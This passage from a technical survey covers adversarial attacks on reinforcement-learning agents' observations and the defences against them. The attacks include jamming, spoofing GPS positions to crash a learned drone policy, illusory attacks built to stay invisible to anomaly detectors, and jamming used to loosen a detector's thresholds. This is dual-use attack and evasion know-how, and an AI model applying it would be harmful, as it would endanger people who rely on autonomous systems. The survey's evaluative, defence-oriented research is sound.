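where $x_t$ is the true observation, $\mathcal I(x_t)$ is what interference turns it into, and the label $i_t$ is 1 if there is interference and 0 if not. Each step has the same independent probability of interference. There are four kinds of $\mathcal I$: a blackout that replaces every value with zero, a frozen frame that repeats the previous observation, random noise, and adversarial noise calculated to mislead the network. Even the adversarial noise strikes at random times.

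The agent, called the causal inference Q-network (CIQ), processes an observation in three steps:

1. One network compresses the observation into an internal state.
2. Another network uses this internal state to estimate whether there is interference.
3. The agent combines its recent internal states and estimates, and passes them to one of two Q-value networks. One is for steps with interference and the other for clean steps.

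During training, the trainer adds the interference and so knows the true label, which controls the switch between the two Q-value networks. The agent also learns to predict this label. In the field, an operator under attack doesn't know the label, so the agent's prediction controls the switch, and the agent can't easily continue this kind of training.

Yang and colleagues give a small example of why labels help. The state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and when it is 1, a blackout makes the agent observe 0 one time in five. Without labels, the agent can learn about state 1 only from the 40% of steps on which it observes a 1. With labels, it knows that a blacked-out 0 was a 1, so it can learn from all 50% of steps on which the state is 1.

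CIQ was tested on balancing a pole on a cart (from sensor readings and from images), landing a spacecraft, and collecting bananas in a 3D world. The next table gives scores for balancing the pole from sensor readings, averaged over the four kinds of interference. A score of 195 counts as solving the task.

| Share of steps with interference | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
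| Ordinary deep Q-network | 195.1 | 115.0 | 68.9 | 32.3 | 22.8 | 19.1 |
| CIQ | 195.1 | 195.1 | 195.1 | 195.0 | 168.2 | 113.1 |

CIQ's advantage is very large, and a bigger network alone doesn't explain it, because another baseline of the same size scored 73.2 at 20% interference. However, training stopped once an agent reached the target, so interference of up to 30% may have had an effect even though the scores were identical.

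Every part of CIQ's design contributed to its score. At 20% interference, CIQ scored 152.1 when its Q-value networks no longer received the estimated labels, 150.1 with only one Q-value network, and 135.1 without true labels in training. It estimated the labels correctly for every blackout test step, but for only 91% of steps with frozen frames.

CIQ still scored 195.0 when interference came in short bursts, although it had been trained with noise that was independent at each step. However, the bursts lasted only 2.2 steps on average and affected 10% of steps, half the share affected during training.

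CIQ did much worse against kinds of interference it had not trained on. Each row of the next table shows a version of CIQ trained on one kind of interference, again at 20%, with scores rounded to whole numbers.

| Trained on | Blackout | Frozen frame | Random noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blackout | 195 | 146 | 131 | 121 |
| Frozen frame | 147 | 195 | 162 | 136 |
| Random noise | 158 | 168 | 195 | 165 |
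| Adversarial noise | 152 | 163 | 163 | 195 |

The scores for blackouts and frozen frames are the most relevant to missing observations. The agent loses the current observation in both cases, but a blackout replaces it with zeros and a frozen frame replaces it with the last value. An agent trained on one scored about 50 points lower on the other. A designer who trains with zeros and then installs software that repeats the last value would therefore lose much of the protection from training, even without an attacker.

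An extended version of CIQ can handle two kinds of interference at once. When Yang and colleagues trained it on only one kind, it scored 195 on that kind, about 154 on the other, and about 100 when the test mixed both. Training on both kinds raised the mixed-test score to 195. An attacker can choose a kind of interference that the designer never considered, so the scores on unfamiliar kinds are a better guide to security than the scores of 195. CIQ still did far better on unfamiliar kinds than the ordinary network, which never scored above 63 on them.

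### Fallback rules and how to exploit them

The simplest defence is a fixed rule for what to do when observations stop. The agent can repeat its last action, stop and wait, slow down, or return to a safe place. Such rules take little computation, are easy to check, and need no training data.

Repeating the last action is common in control engineering, but it works only while that action remains suitable. Yang and colleagues tested an agent that repeats the action from its last clean observation when it estimates that there is interference. In the tests with short bursts of interference, this agent scored 131.4 at pole balancing, compared with 112.3 for an ordinary network. In the banana game it scored 9.1, slightly below the ordinary network's 9.4.

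Karamzade and colleagues compared three agents on four robot-arm tasks. The first waited, doing nothing until a new observation arrived. The second acted on the latest observation it had, however old. The third was DA-Dreamer. The table gives their success rates with delays of 0 to 5 steps.

| Task | Waiting | Latest observation | DA-Dreamer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Press a button behind a wall | 0% | 99% | 90% |
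| Close a drawer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slide a plate | 0% | 69% | 97% |
| Reach a target | 5% | 100% | 100% |

The waiting agent failed because it ran out of time. Karamzade and colleagues had shortened the episodes to 50 steps to make delays matter, so the comparison is hard on an agent that waits. It still shows that an attacker may not need to cause dangerous movement, because short delays are enough to make a waiting agent fail a task with a deadline.

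Acting on the latest observation worked well for short delays but poorly for most tasks with long ones. With delays of about 20 steps, its success rate fell to 12% on the button task, 5% on the plate task and 25% on the reaching task, compared with 91%, 45% and 100% for DA-Dreamer. Its success rate on the drawer-closing task was still 100%.

A fallback rule also gives the attacker a way to control the agent. Whoever can block observations can decide when the agent follows its fallback $F$ instead of its policy $\pi$. If the agent then followed $F$ to the end, this would cost it

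$$V^{\pi}(s)-V^{F}(s),$$

and the attacker can wait for the state $s$ in which the difference is greatest. For a rule that repeats the last action, this is just before an important turn. For a rule that stops the agent, it is wherever stopping is most dangerous. A car that brakes whenever its camera fails is fairly safe in a car park but not on a level crossing. Karamzade and colleagues make a similar point about faults: a car that detects a sudden obstacle may not be able to wait for its slower sensors, and even braking may be the wrong response.

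In the drone example, hovering when fixes are missing can help or hurt. Suppose the mast is dead ahead when an attacker blocks three fixes. If the drone repeats its last action, it crashes, for a return of about −97. If it hovers for three seconds and then continues, it lands three seconds late and loses less than 2 from its expected return of 61. Hovering is clearly better here, but an attacker who blocks every second fix can make the drone hover half the time. The flight then takes 100 seconds instead of 50, and the landing is worth only 37. Under continuous jamming, the drone never arrives, and hovering eventually drains its battery.

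An attacker may need to block even fewer observations to exploit a rule with a threshold. Suppose the drone abandons its delivery and flies home after losing five fixes in a row. If it randomly loses 10% of its fixes, it will turn back on about one 50-second flight in 2,400. An attacker who blocks five consecutive fixes on each flight also removes 10% of them, but stops every delivery. Raising the threshold to ten fixes would force the attacker to block twice as many, but would also let the drone fly twice as long without knowing where it is.

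Designers can limit the damage by making the fallback action depend on the situation. A drone, for example, might hover when it is near an obstacle and has a recent estimate of its position, but continue slowly over an open field. To defend against attacks, designers would need to evaluate the rule at the worst place and time an attacker could trigger it. They would also need to check what the agent does when observations return, since an attacker may trigger the rule many times in one flight.

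### Testing against chosen losses

The experiments in this section drop or delay observations at random. Even when losses depend on the state, as in Chasalow and colleagues' fog, they follow a rule that stays fixed regardless of what the agent has learned. These tests can't show how the defences would perform against an attacker with a budget.

A fair test gives every attacker the same budget. In a 195-step run of the pole-balancing task, a budget of 20% lets an attacker block 39 observations. One attacker could block them at random, another in one continuous stretch, and a third on a schedule learned to do the most harm. A designer would learn almost nothing about long blackouts from random losses alone, because at a rate of 20% the chance of losing every observation in a given ten-step stretch is about one in ten million.

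The learned schedule should be trained separately against each defence, and the attacker should have access to that defence's design. A schedule that defeats an ordinary network might block the wrong steps against DA-Dreamer, which can use prediction to handle some gaps but not others. Testing all the defences against the same schedule would then favour the defence that the schedule was least suited to attack.

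Tests should also vary what the attacker can see, from the true state to only the fact that a message is being sent. If attackers at these two extremes do similar harm, hiding the state from them is a weak defence.

An attack model for delays should let the attacker choose how long to hold each observation, up to a limit, and release observations out of order. DA-Dreamer can process out-of-order observations, but the regret bound for delays assumes that they arrive in order. The limit should sometimes exceed the longest delay used in training, because an attacker has no reason to stay within the training range.

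Designers would have to repeat each test with the values their software substitutes for missing observations. In CIQ's results, blackouts and frozen frames differ by about 50 points, which is enough to change which defence looks best. Reports should include the score without an attack, the lowest score at each attack budget, and how often the attacker triggered a fallback.

In small problems, the worst schedule can be calculated exactly with the attacker's decision process described earlier. For example, Chasalow and colleagues' grid has 64 cells and a pond that is either flooded or not, which makes 128 true states. A trained agent that reuses its last complete observation can remember at most 192 combinations of cell and colour, and a budget of up to 20 blocks has 21 levels. Together these give about 516,000 combinations, few enough for an ordinary computer to solve the problem. Researchers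 could also use the exact answer to check how close a learned attacker comes to the worst case before relying on one in problems too large to solve exactly.

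## Falsifying observations

A spoofer has far more options than a jammer, because it also chooses what the agent receives. Researchers usually limit these options by fixing which false states the spoofer may report.

### The state-adversarial decision process

The standard model is the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) writes it as $(\mathcal S,\mathcal A,\mathcal B,P,r,\gamma)$. The new element is $\mathcal B(s)$, the set of states that the attacker may report when the true state is $s$. For the drone, this set might contain every position within 20 metres of the real one.

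The attacker $g$ picks a false state $\tilde s$ from this set, and the policy acts on it. In the true state $s$, the agent therefore behaves as if its policy were

$$\pi_g(a\mid s)=\sum_{\tilde s\in\mathcal B(s)}g(\tilde s\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid\tilde s).$$

This is the map $K$ from earlier, with a limit on which states it can output. The attacker can affect the true state only through the actions it induces the drone to take.

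### Why the best attack is a decision problem

As with blocking, an attacker facing a fixed policy has an MDP to solve, because the policy is just another part of its environment. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define this MDP for a policy that uses only the latest observation. The attacker's action is the false state it reports, and the transition probabilities and rewards are

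$$\bar P(s'\mid s,\tilde s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde s)P(s'\mid s,a),\qquad \bar r(s,\tilde s)=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\,r(s,a).$$

The attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's, so the attacker gains what the agent loses. An attacker who knows the policy and the environment can calculate the best attack with standard methods. An attacker without this knowledge can learn an attack by reinforcement learning, using only the states and rewards it sees while practising on the agent.

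The main difficulty is the number of possible false reports. If the drone can be in 1,000 places and the attacker can report any of them, the attacker has 1,000 actions to compare in every state. With camera images, the number is vastly larger. Russo and Proutiere therefore use DDPG, a learning algorithm that outputs a list of continuous numbers and doesn't have to compare every option.

### Why the defender may have no best policy

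An ordinary MDP always has a memoryless policy that is best from every starting state, but an SA-MDP may not.

Suppose the drone comes to one of two forks. The left branch is safe at fork A and the right branch is safe at fork B. A safe choice earns 1 and an unsafe one earns 0. The attacker can make each fork look like the other. A drone that always goes left is guaranteed 1 at A, and one that always goes right is guaranteed 1 at B. No memoryless policy can guarantee both, because the attacker can make the drone do at B whatever it would do on seeing A. Tossing a coin earns 0.5 on average at either fork. None of these policies is best at both forks, so which is preferable depends on how often the drone reaches each one.

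Memory can solve the problem if the drone always passes a tower before A and a lake before B, and the attacker can't disguise either landmark. A drone that remembers which one it passed can ignore the false report and earn a reward of 1 at both forks.

Russo and Proutiere tested how much memory helps by comparing policies with and without a recurrent network on two simple control tasks. In one, a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Their learned attack reduced the return on this task by 49.9% for a memoryless policy and 16.8% for a recurrent one. On the other task, balancing a pole, the losses were closer, at 16.5% and 13.8%. They trained only one recurrent policy per task, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

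The negative result has an important exception. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, consider attacks in which no allowed false state would change the best action. The ordinary optimal policy is then also the best one under attack, and they argue that most practical tasks are like this. The assumption is reasonable for faint noise in an image, but it fails for a spoofed position near the mast, where an action that is right at one point can be fatal 20 metres away.

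### From one-step attacks to learned attackers

The first attacks, from 2017, did no planning. Sandy Huang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on image classifiers, to shift every number in the observation slightly in the direction that weakens the policy's preference for its favourite action:

$$\tilde s=s+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(\pi(\cdot\mid s),a^*)\big),$$

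where $a^*$ is the favourite action and $L$ measures how far the policy is from choosing it. A later version, from 2018, pushes the agent towards the action with the lowest Q-value instead.

Neither version accounts for where the induced action leads. Qiaoben and colleagues show why this matters with a small grid world in which the routes to the goal and to a trap pass through the same cell, and both continue to the right from there. An attacker who always pushes the agent off its preferred action will divert it at this cell, keeping it out of the trap. The best attack leaves the agent alone there and misleads it afterwards. The attacker that Qiaoben and colleagues propose first trains a policy to earn as little reward as possible, then alters the observations so that the victim imitates that policy.

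Russo and Proutiere measured the difference on the hill-climbing task, in which the agent loses a point for every step until it reaches the top. Each score is an average over 500 episodes.

| Attack | Average score |
|---|---:|
| None | −103.4 |
| One-step gradient attack | −134.6 |
| Learned attack | −163.2 |
| Learned attack that also uses the policy's gradients in training | −173.6 |

All three attackers had the same limit on the size of each change. The learned attack in the third row did about twice as much harm as the gradient attack, even though it doesn't require knowledge of the victim's network, as the gradient attack does. In the video game Pong, the attacker could move only one object by one pixel in each frame. After about 500 games of practice, it reduced an agent with a perfect record to nearly the lowest possible score.

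Li and colleagues report a more recent comparison on four simulated robots. In the next table, MAD is a one-step attack that changes the policy's action as much as possible, while SA-RL and PA-AD are learned attacks. All the victim policies had ordinary training with no defence.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | MAD | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper | 3081 | 2923 | 1763 | 79 | 823 |
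| Walker2d | 4662 | 4628 | 4507 | 719 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 | 4463 | 918 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant | 5381 | 5329 | 1768 | −1398 | −3107 |

PA-AD reduces the Walker2d policy's return by 93%, while MAD reduces it by 3%, so a designer who tested only with MAD might conclude that the policy was safe. Neither learned attack is stronger on every robot, so even the lowest score in a table row may be well above the true worst case.

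Russo and Proutiere also prove an upper limit on the harm. Let $\alpha$ be the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that an allowed false state can cause, and let $R$ be the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. An attack $\chi$ then satisfies

$$\lVert V^\pi-V^{\pi\circ\chi}\rVert_\infty\le\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\big(R+\gamma\lVert V^\pi\rVert_\infty\big).$$

Policies whose actions vary smoothly with the observation have a small $\alpha$, so they should be harder to attack. But the limit is very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$, $R=1$ and a policy that earns 1 at every step, the return is 100 and the right-hand side is $20{,}000\alpha$. No attack can reduce the return by more than 200, so the limit is uninformative once $\alpha$ reaches 0.01.

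### How sensor spoofing differs

These attackers may change each observation by up to $\varepsilon$, and usually they can choose a new change at every step. A spoofed satellite position has different limits. Write $e_t$ for the difference between the reported position and the true one. The two kinds of limit are

$$\lVert e_t\rVert\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lVert e_{t+1}-e_t\rVert\le\rho .$$

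The limit on the left restricts the size of the error, and the limit on the right restricts how quickly it can change. If $\varepsilon$ is 5 metres, the attacker can report a position 5 metres too far east in one second and 5 metres too far west in the next. This is a 10-metre jump relative to the drone's real movement, and software that predicts the next fix from the drone's speed would detect it. Under a drift limit of 1 metre per second, the attacker can't make this jump, but it can move the reported position 20 metres away from the true one in 20 seconds and keep going.

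A spoofed position can drift far from the true one and stay wrong for a long time while remaining physically plausible. A policy trained to tolerate errors of up to 5 metres has no protection once the error exceeds that. Training the policy to respond similarly to nearby positions doesn't help much either, because a policy that responded alike to positions hundreds of metres apart could not navigate.

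### Satellite spoofing against a learned drone policy

Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, apply this kind of limit to a learned policy. They say nobody had previously shown that position spoofing could make a drone with such a policy collide.

The simulated drone chooses its speed and turning angle ten times a second. It receives a depth image, which shows how far away the objects in front of it are, and the distance and direction to its target. The distance and direction depend on the drone's estimate of its own position, which the attacker can falsify. The attacker can't alter the depth image.

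Jung and colleagues model two attackers. The unrestricted one can report any position at any time. It knows the policy and the drone's true position, and can estimate what the depth image shows. It searches for a false position that will make the policy steer the drone into an obstacle.

The restricted attacker has to evade a check in PX4, a widely used autopilot. PX4 predicts the drone's position from its motion and ignores a satellite fix that differs too much from the prediction. If it ignores fixes for long enough, it can treat this as a sign of spoofing. In a separate simulation of PX4, Jung and colleagues found that an attacker could move the estimated position by about 1 metre per second without triggering this check, so the restricted attacker uses a steady drift at this rate. It needs to know the drone's true position but not the policy.

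In tests of the restricted attack, an obstacle stood 100 metres ahead of the drone and the target was 150 metres ahead, either directly behind the obstacle or 30 metres to one side. In both layouts, the drone flew around the obstacle and reached the target without the attack, but hit the obstacle with it. The unrestricted attacker also caused a collision.

The collisions happened even though the depth image was accurate throughout. Jung and colleagues attribute them to the use of a single network for both avoiding obstacles and heading for the target, so a false target position can outweigh a correct view of an obstacle. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test a drone with a separate system for avoiding obstacles.

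Jung and colleagues use example flight paths to show that such a collision is possible, but they give no success rate. They ran the autopilot and the learned policy in separate simulations and applied the drift limit from one to the other. In a combined system, the drone's reaction to the false position might change what the autopilot's check detects. They acknowledge this, and that an attacker would need radar or a clear view of the drone to know its exact position.

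### Illusory attacks

PX4's check compares each fix with a prediction. An attacker could go further and make the whole sequence of false observations look like a normal run. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) call an attack perfectly illusory if the agent's observations and actions have the same probability distribution as without an attack, while the true states and rewards differ. A detector that uses only data from the attacked sensors cannot find such an attack, however much data it has.

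An attacker can falsify observations by simulating a second copy of the environment. The attacker chooses a false starting state for the copy, updates it using the agent's real actions, and shows the agent the resulting observations. Suppose the agent has to balance a pole on a cart, and the pole is equally likely to start leaning left or right. The attacker starts the copy in the mirror image of the true state. When the real pole leans left, the agent sees it leaning right and pushes the cart to the right. This straightens the simulated pole but makes the real one fall.

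A perfect illusory attack is possible only if the same actions can lead to more than one sequence of observations. If a drone always starts from the same pad and its actions have completely predictable results, only the true sequence of observations is consistent with its actions. Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that some environments allow no perfect illusory attack.

For such cases they propose R-illusory attacks, which an attacker can learn by trading harm against consistency:

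$$\min_{\nu}\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t r_t+\lambda\,D\big(\Pr\nolimits_\nu(\cdot\mid o_t,a_t),\,p(\cdot\mid o_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of the next observation without an attack, $\Pr_\nu$ is its distribution under attack $\nu$, and $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. A larger $\lambda$ makes the attacker more cautious.

To measure how much this caution weakens the attacks, Franzmeyer and colleagues tested them on four simulated control tasks. Their detector was a neural network that predicted each observation from the previous one and the agent's action. It raised an alarm if any prediction was too far off, and they set its threshold so that 3% of normal runs caused a false alarm. The table gives the harm to an undefended agent, on a scale where 0 means no harm and 100 is roughly the most harm any attack achieved.

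| Attack | Harm | Caught by the detector |
|---|---:|---|
| Learned attack with only a size limit | 87 | Almost always |
| R-illusory | 67 | Very rarely |
| Perfect illusory | 57 | No more often than a normal run |

An attacker who stays completely hidden therefore does about a third less harm. If an attack does no harm once the detector raises the alarm, the perfect illusory attack is the better choice when the detector would catch the first attack more than 34% of the time, since $87\times(1-0.34)$ is about 57.

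The detection rate for R-illusory attacks is low partly because the attacker trains to minimise almost exactly what the detector measures, which is the gap between each observation and the normal prediction. A detector that examined longer stretches of history might do better. Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed videos of the attacks to ten people, who easily recognised the ordinary attacks but called R-illusory runs suspicious about as often as normal ones. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

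An illusory attack has to alter the readings of every sensor that could contradict it. In the pole-balancing task, Franzmeyer and colleagues tested agents with one channel that the attacker couldn't alter, and an unaltered reading of the pole helped the agent more than an unaltered reading of the cart. Similarly, a drone's accurate camera image could expose a false position, but only if the drone compares the two. The policy that Jung and colleagues attacked received both the camera image and the position, and the drone still crashed.

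### Changing what an image means

Franzmeyer and colleagues used observations of at most 17 numbers. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2025), Sun, Liu and colleagues pursued a similar aim for camera images. They argue that recent defences looked strong mainly because the attacks on them were weak. Small pixel changes barely alter what an image shows, so a pedestrian at a crossing is still visible under the noise, and a good defence can remove it.

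The SHIFT attack uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a realistic image in many small steps. The model learns to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions. At each step, the attacker nudges the false frame towards an image that would make the victim choose an action that is harmful in the true state. A second network, trained to recognise normal frames, keeps the result realistic.

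SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O builds each false frame from the true history, so it might show a car the real street with the pedestrian missing. SHIFT-I builds on the false frames it has already shown, much like an illusory attack, so it might show the car that it has already passed the crossing. Sun and colleagues call SHIFT "policy-agnostic" because the diffusion model doesn't need retraining for a new victim. The attacker still needs the true state, as well as the victim's policy and Q-values to steer each image.

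SHIFT was tested against five defences. SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN use robust training, while DP-DQN and DMBP use their own diffusion models to reconstruct the true image. The next table gives average scores over ten runs in two games, and its percentages are the shares of steps that the attacker targets. Without an attack, an undefended agent scores 34 in Freeway, where it guides a chicken across a busy road, and 75 in the shooting game Doom.

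| Defence | Freeway, SHIFT-O 25% | Freeway, SHIFT-O 100% | Freeway, SHIFT-I 100% | Doom, SHIFT-O 25% | Doom, SHIFT-O 100% | Doom, SHIFT-I 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 20 | 1 | 12 | 55 | −354 | −318 |
| SA-DQN | 28 | 19 | 19 | 62 | −375 | −337 |
| WocaR-DQN | 27 | 20 | 20 | −38 | −300 | −310 |
| CAR-DQN | 21 | 10 | 15 | 61 | −335 | −336 |
| DP-DQN | 28 | 22 | 11 | 64 | −116 | −303 |
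| DMBP | 31 | 22 | 19 | 65 | −185 | −302 |

No defence works well when the attacker can falsify every frame. But the claim that SHIFT "can break all known defenses" is too strong for SHIFT-O at 25%, which barely harms the two diffusion defences in either game. The table also leaves some doubt about how much the attacks lower the defended agents' scores, because Sun and colleagues give an unattacked score only for the undefended agent.

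SHIFT-I is much more damaging to the diffusion defences in Freeway, where DP-DQN scores slightly lower than no defence. This makes sense because these defences use recent frames to correct the current one, and SHIFT-I falsifies the recent frames to be consistent with the current false one. Sun and colleagues also report strong results for SHIFT-I at 25%, but that figure is misleading because the attacker keeps showing the agent false frames from the imaginary run between targeted steps.

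A comparison with older attacks on DP-DQN in Freeway supports the argument about meaning. The agent scored 28.5 points under the strongest pixel-noise attack and 27.2 when the image was rotated by one degree, compared with 21.8 under SHIFT-O and 10.6 under SHIFT-I. The rotation changed the agent's action slightly more often than SHIFT-O did (on 27% of steps against 23%), but those changes did less harm.

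According to Sun and colleagues, an attacker must trade off changing the meaning of the image, staying consistent with what the agent has already seen, and staying close to the truth. Pixel noise achieves only the last two. In SHIFT-O, a pedestrian may vanish between frames, which an agent could notice. SHIFT-I avoids this, but one true frame would expose the deception. They leave open whether any attack can do better on all three. Their evidence on realism is also weaker than it looks, because they judge realism with the same kind of network that guides the attack.

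### Real sensors, partial knowledge and combined attacks

Few of these attack budgets match what an attacker could do to a real sensor. A cap on the change to each pixel makes calculation easier, but no one interferes with a camera in that way from outside. Jung and colleagues' drift limit is more realistic because it comes from the check that the attacker has to pass. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) printed a misleading pattern and placed it in view of a real toy robot that navigated by camera. They report that the attack worked despite printing errors and varied viewing angles. In such an attack the camera works correctly, and the attacker is limited by where the pattern can be placed and how it looks as the robot moves.

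Most of these attacks also assume that the attacker knows an unrealistic amount about the policy. Pan and colleagues sort attacks by whether the attacker needs the policy's architecture, its parameters, or the ability to query it with test inputs. An attacker who can only make queries has to estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time, which takes two queries per value, or 14,112 queries per frame for an image of 84 by 84 pixels. Pan and colleagues reduce the number of queries by testing only some of the pixels and reusing the same change on later frames. Their attacker doesn't need to know the policy's architecture or parameters, but still has to read and alter the agent's observations.

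Attackers find it harder to do without knowledge of the true state than knowledge of the policy. Russo and Proutiere's attacker sees the true state even when it knows nothing about the policy. The perfect illusory attack suggests one way to avoid needing the true state, since after the first step it needs only a simulator and the agent's actions. Someone watching a drone from the ground might be able to estimate its actions, but it's unclear how quickly errors in those estimates would make the attack detectable.

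An attacker could also block observations first and then falsify them. Jung et al., Franzmeyer et al. and Sun et al. all model attackers who falsify observations but never block them. Of the works discussed earlier, Yang et al. come closest with a test that mixed two kinds of interference, but these occurred at random rather than in a planned order.

The order matters because a gap in observations makes an agent less certain and therefore easier to deceive. Suppose the detector in the earlier system, where deviations grow by 20% per step, accepts any observation within three standard deviations of the prediction. If no observations have been lost, the standard deviation is 1 and the detector accepts an error of up to 3. After four blocked observations, the variance of the next prediction is $1.44\times7.50+1=11.8$, so the standard deviation is 3.4 and the detector accepts an error of up to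 10.3. Jamming for four steps therefore more than triples the error an attacker can introduce without being detected.

Keeping the threshold at 3 would not fix this. After the same gap, the detector would reject about 38% of genuine observations, which would prolong the outage and help the attacker. It might be better to check the first observations after a gap against another sensor.

The attacker's decision process for blocking observations already includes the agent's memory and the remaining budget, so extending the model to combined attacks would only need one more kind of action, sending a false observation. A useful experiment would compare an attacker who can both block and falsify observations with one who can only block and one who can only falsify, giving all three the same total budget. It would also account for the possibility that a missing observation itself raises an alarm.

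## Detecting and withstanding false observations

An agent can withstand some false observations without detecting them if its policy changes little when its observations change slightly, or if the policy accounts for an opponent who chose those observations. The agent can also try to detect false observations and replace them. Both kinds of defence need to be tested against an attacker who knows about them, and many published defences have not been.

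### Training the policy to react less

A false observation does no harm if it leads to the same action as the true one. Huan Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the SA-MDP, therefore penalise a policy for acting differently in nearby states. Training maximises

$$J(\pi)-\kappa\,\mathbb E_s\Big[\max_{\tilde s\in\mathcal B(s)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)\big)\Big],$$

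where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far two sets of action probabilities differ and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the penalty. At each step, the trainer searches the allowed false states for the one that changes the policy's actions most. It then adjusts the network to shrink that change.

Designers can also train the policy against an attacker who tries to minimise its return. This targets the harm directly, but it can greatly reduce performance when there is no attack. Li and colleagues measured this reduction in December 2025 on four simulated robots. In the next table, "worst" is the lowest average score under any of six attacks.

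| Robot | Ordinary training: no attack | Worst | Strongest attacker: no attack | Worst | BARPO: no attack | Worst |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper | 3081 | 79 | 2101 | 1001 | 3684 | 1340 |
| Walker2d | 4662 | 336 | 2095 | 1270 | 4732 | 2699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 | −213 | 1412 | 1079 | 4837 | 3181 |
| Ant | 5381 | −3107 | 1709 | 1648 | 5024 | 2825 |

Training against the strongest attacker made the policies much harder to disrupt, but their scores without an attack fell by between 32% and 72%.

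Li and colleagues argue that this loss is avoidable. They assume, as before, that no allowed false state would change the best action, so ordinary and robust training share the same best policy. Robust training can fail to find that policy because it improves a policy in small steps and stops when no small step helps. A very strong attacker sharply lowers the score of every vulnerable policy, including those that lie between a mediocre robust policy and a good one, so training gets stuck at the mediocre one. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, this happened from about a third of the starting policies.

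The proposed remedy, BARPO, mixes some ordinary training with training against a weaker attacker, who looks for the false state that changes the policy's actions most rather than the one that does the most harm. On three of the four robots, BARPO's policy scored higher under its worst attack than the policy trained against the strongest attacker did under no attack. BARPO's worst score was higher than that of the best of three earlier robust methods by 154% on Walker2d but only 4% on Hopper.

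BARPO is one of the better-tested defences, because two of the six attacks used against it were trained against the policy they targeted. Even so, BARPO policies lost between 34% and 64% of their ordinary return under the most harmful attack. On Hopper, that attack was not one of the two trained ones, which suggests that training had not produced the worst possible attack. All six attacks changed each reading only slightly, so the results don't cover large errors, such as a drone receiving a position that is 20 metres off.

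### Keeping the task learnable

A trainer can limit the strength of each attack to suit the situation instead of changing the attacker's goal. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a narrow bridge that an agent must cross. An attacker who removes all useful information on the bridge makes the task impossible, and the agent learns nothing from failing, although the same attack would be good practice in open country.

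Their January 2026 method requires every training attack to leave part of the return within reach. For a state $s$ and action $a$, the best policy under the attack must still be able to earn

$$Q^{\text{attack}}(s,a)\ge Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\big[Q^{\text{clean}}(s,a)-Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big].$$

If the best achievable return is 60 without an attack and 10 under the worst one, $\alpha=0.6$ requires an attack that leaves at least 40 achievable. In practice, these best values are unknown, so a network estimates the return of a recent copy of the policy under attacks of different sizes. A standard gradient attack gives the direction in which to shift the observation. The trainer then finds the largest of 40 candidate sizes that preserves enough return, and draws the attack's size at random from a distribution based on that size.

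The choice of $\alpha$ also determines how much ordinary return the agent gives up for safety. Roughly, the agent switches to a safer action only if the gain in worst-case return exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in ordinary return. With $\alpha=0.6$, a detour that lowers the drone's ordinary return by 2 has to raise its worst-case return by more than 3.

Schott and colleagues fine-tuned a trained HalfCheetah policy for 30 million steps. Values of $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.7 gave good scores across a range of attack sizes, and 0.6 worked best. Policies trained on attacks of one fixed size were robust mainly at that size. Policies trained on random sizes were robust to a wider range, but scored lower than those trained with the new method, both with and without an attack.

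The evidence is still thin, with one robot and three training runs per setting. The main comparison tests each policy with the same gradient attack used in its training. Schott and colleagues report similar tendencies for other attack methods, but their main tests don't include an attacker that learns against the finished policy. This omission matters because learned attackers did far more harm than one-step attacks in the robot experiments by Li and colleagues.

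### Counting the harm of a successful attack

A policy that rarely changes its action under attack can still perform very badly when its action does change. Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated motorway, where every policy scores about 22 without an attack. RADIAL and WocaR are earlier robust training methods, and the three methods whose names begin with RAD- are the team's own.

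| Defence | Score under attack | Attempts that changed the action | Attempted attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RAD-CHT | 20.1 | 60% | 8 |
| RAD-PPO | 18 | 10% | 7 |
| RAD-DRN | 9.9 | 40% | 6 |
| WocaR | 6.63 | 12% | 6 |
| RADIAL | 4.16 | 5% | 6 |

RADIAL changed its action least often and had the lowest score. The numbers come from an example set and can't be plain averages over all runs. With six attack attempts per run and a 5% success rate, at least 70% of runs would contain no changed action, which should keep RADIAL's average above 15. The scores may cover only runs in which an attack succeeded. If so, they are still useful as a measure of how well each policy recovers.

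The new methods minimise regret, defined here as the difference between a policy's return without an attack and its return under attack. In the earlier discussion of delays, regret meant the distance from the best policy. For example, a driver with low regret under attack leaves enough room around other cars that a small error in a reported distance hardly matters.

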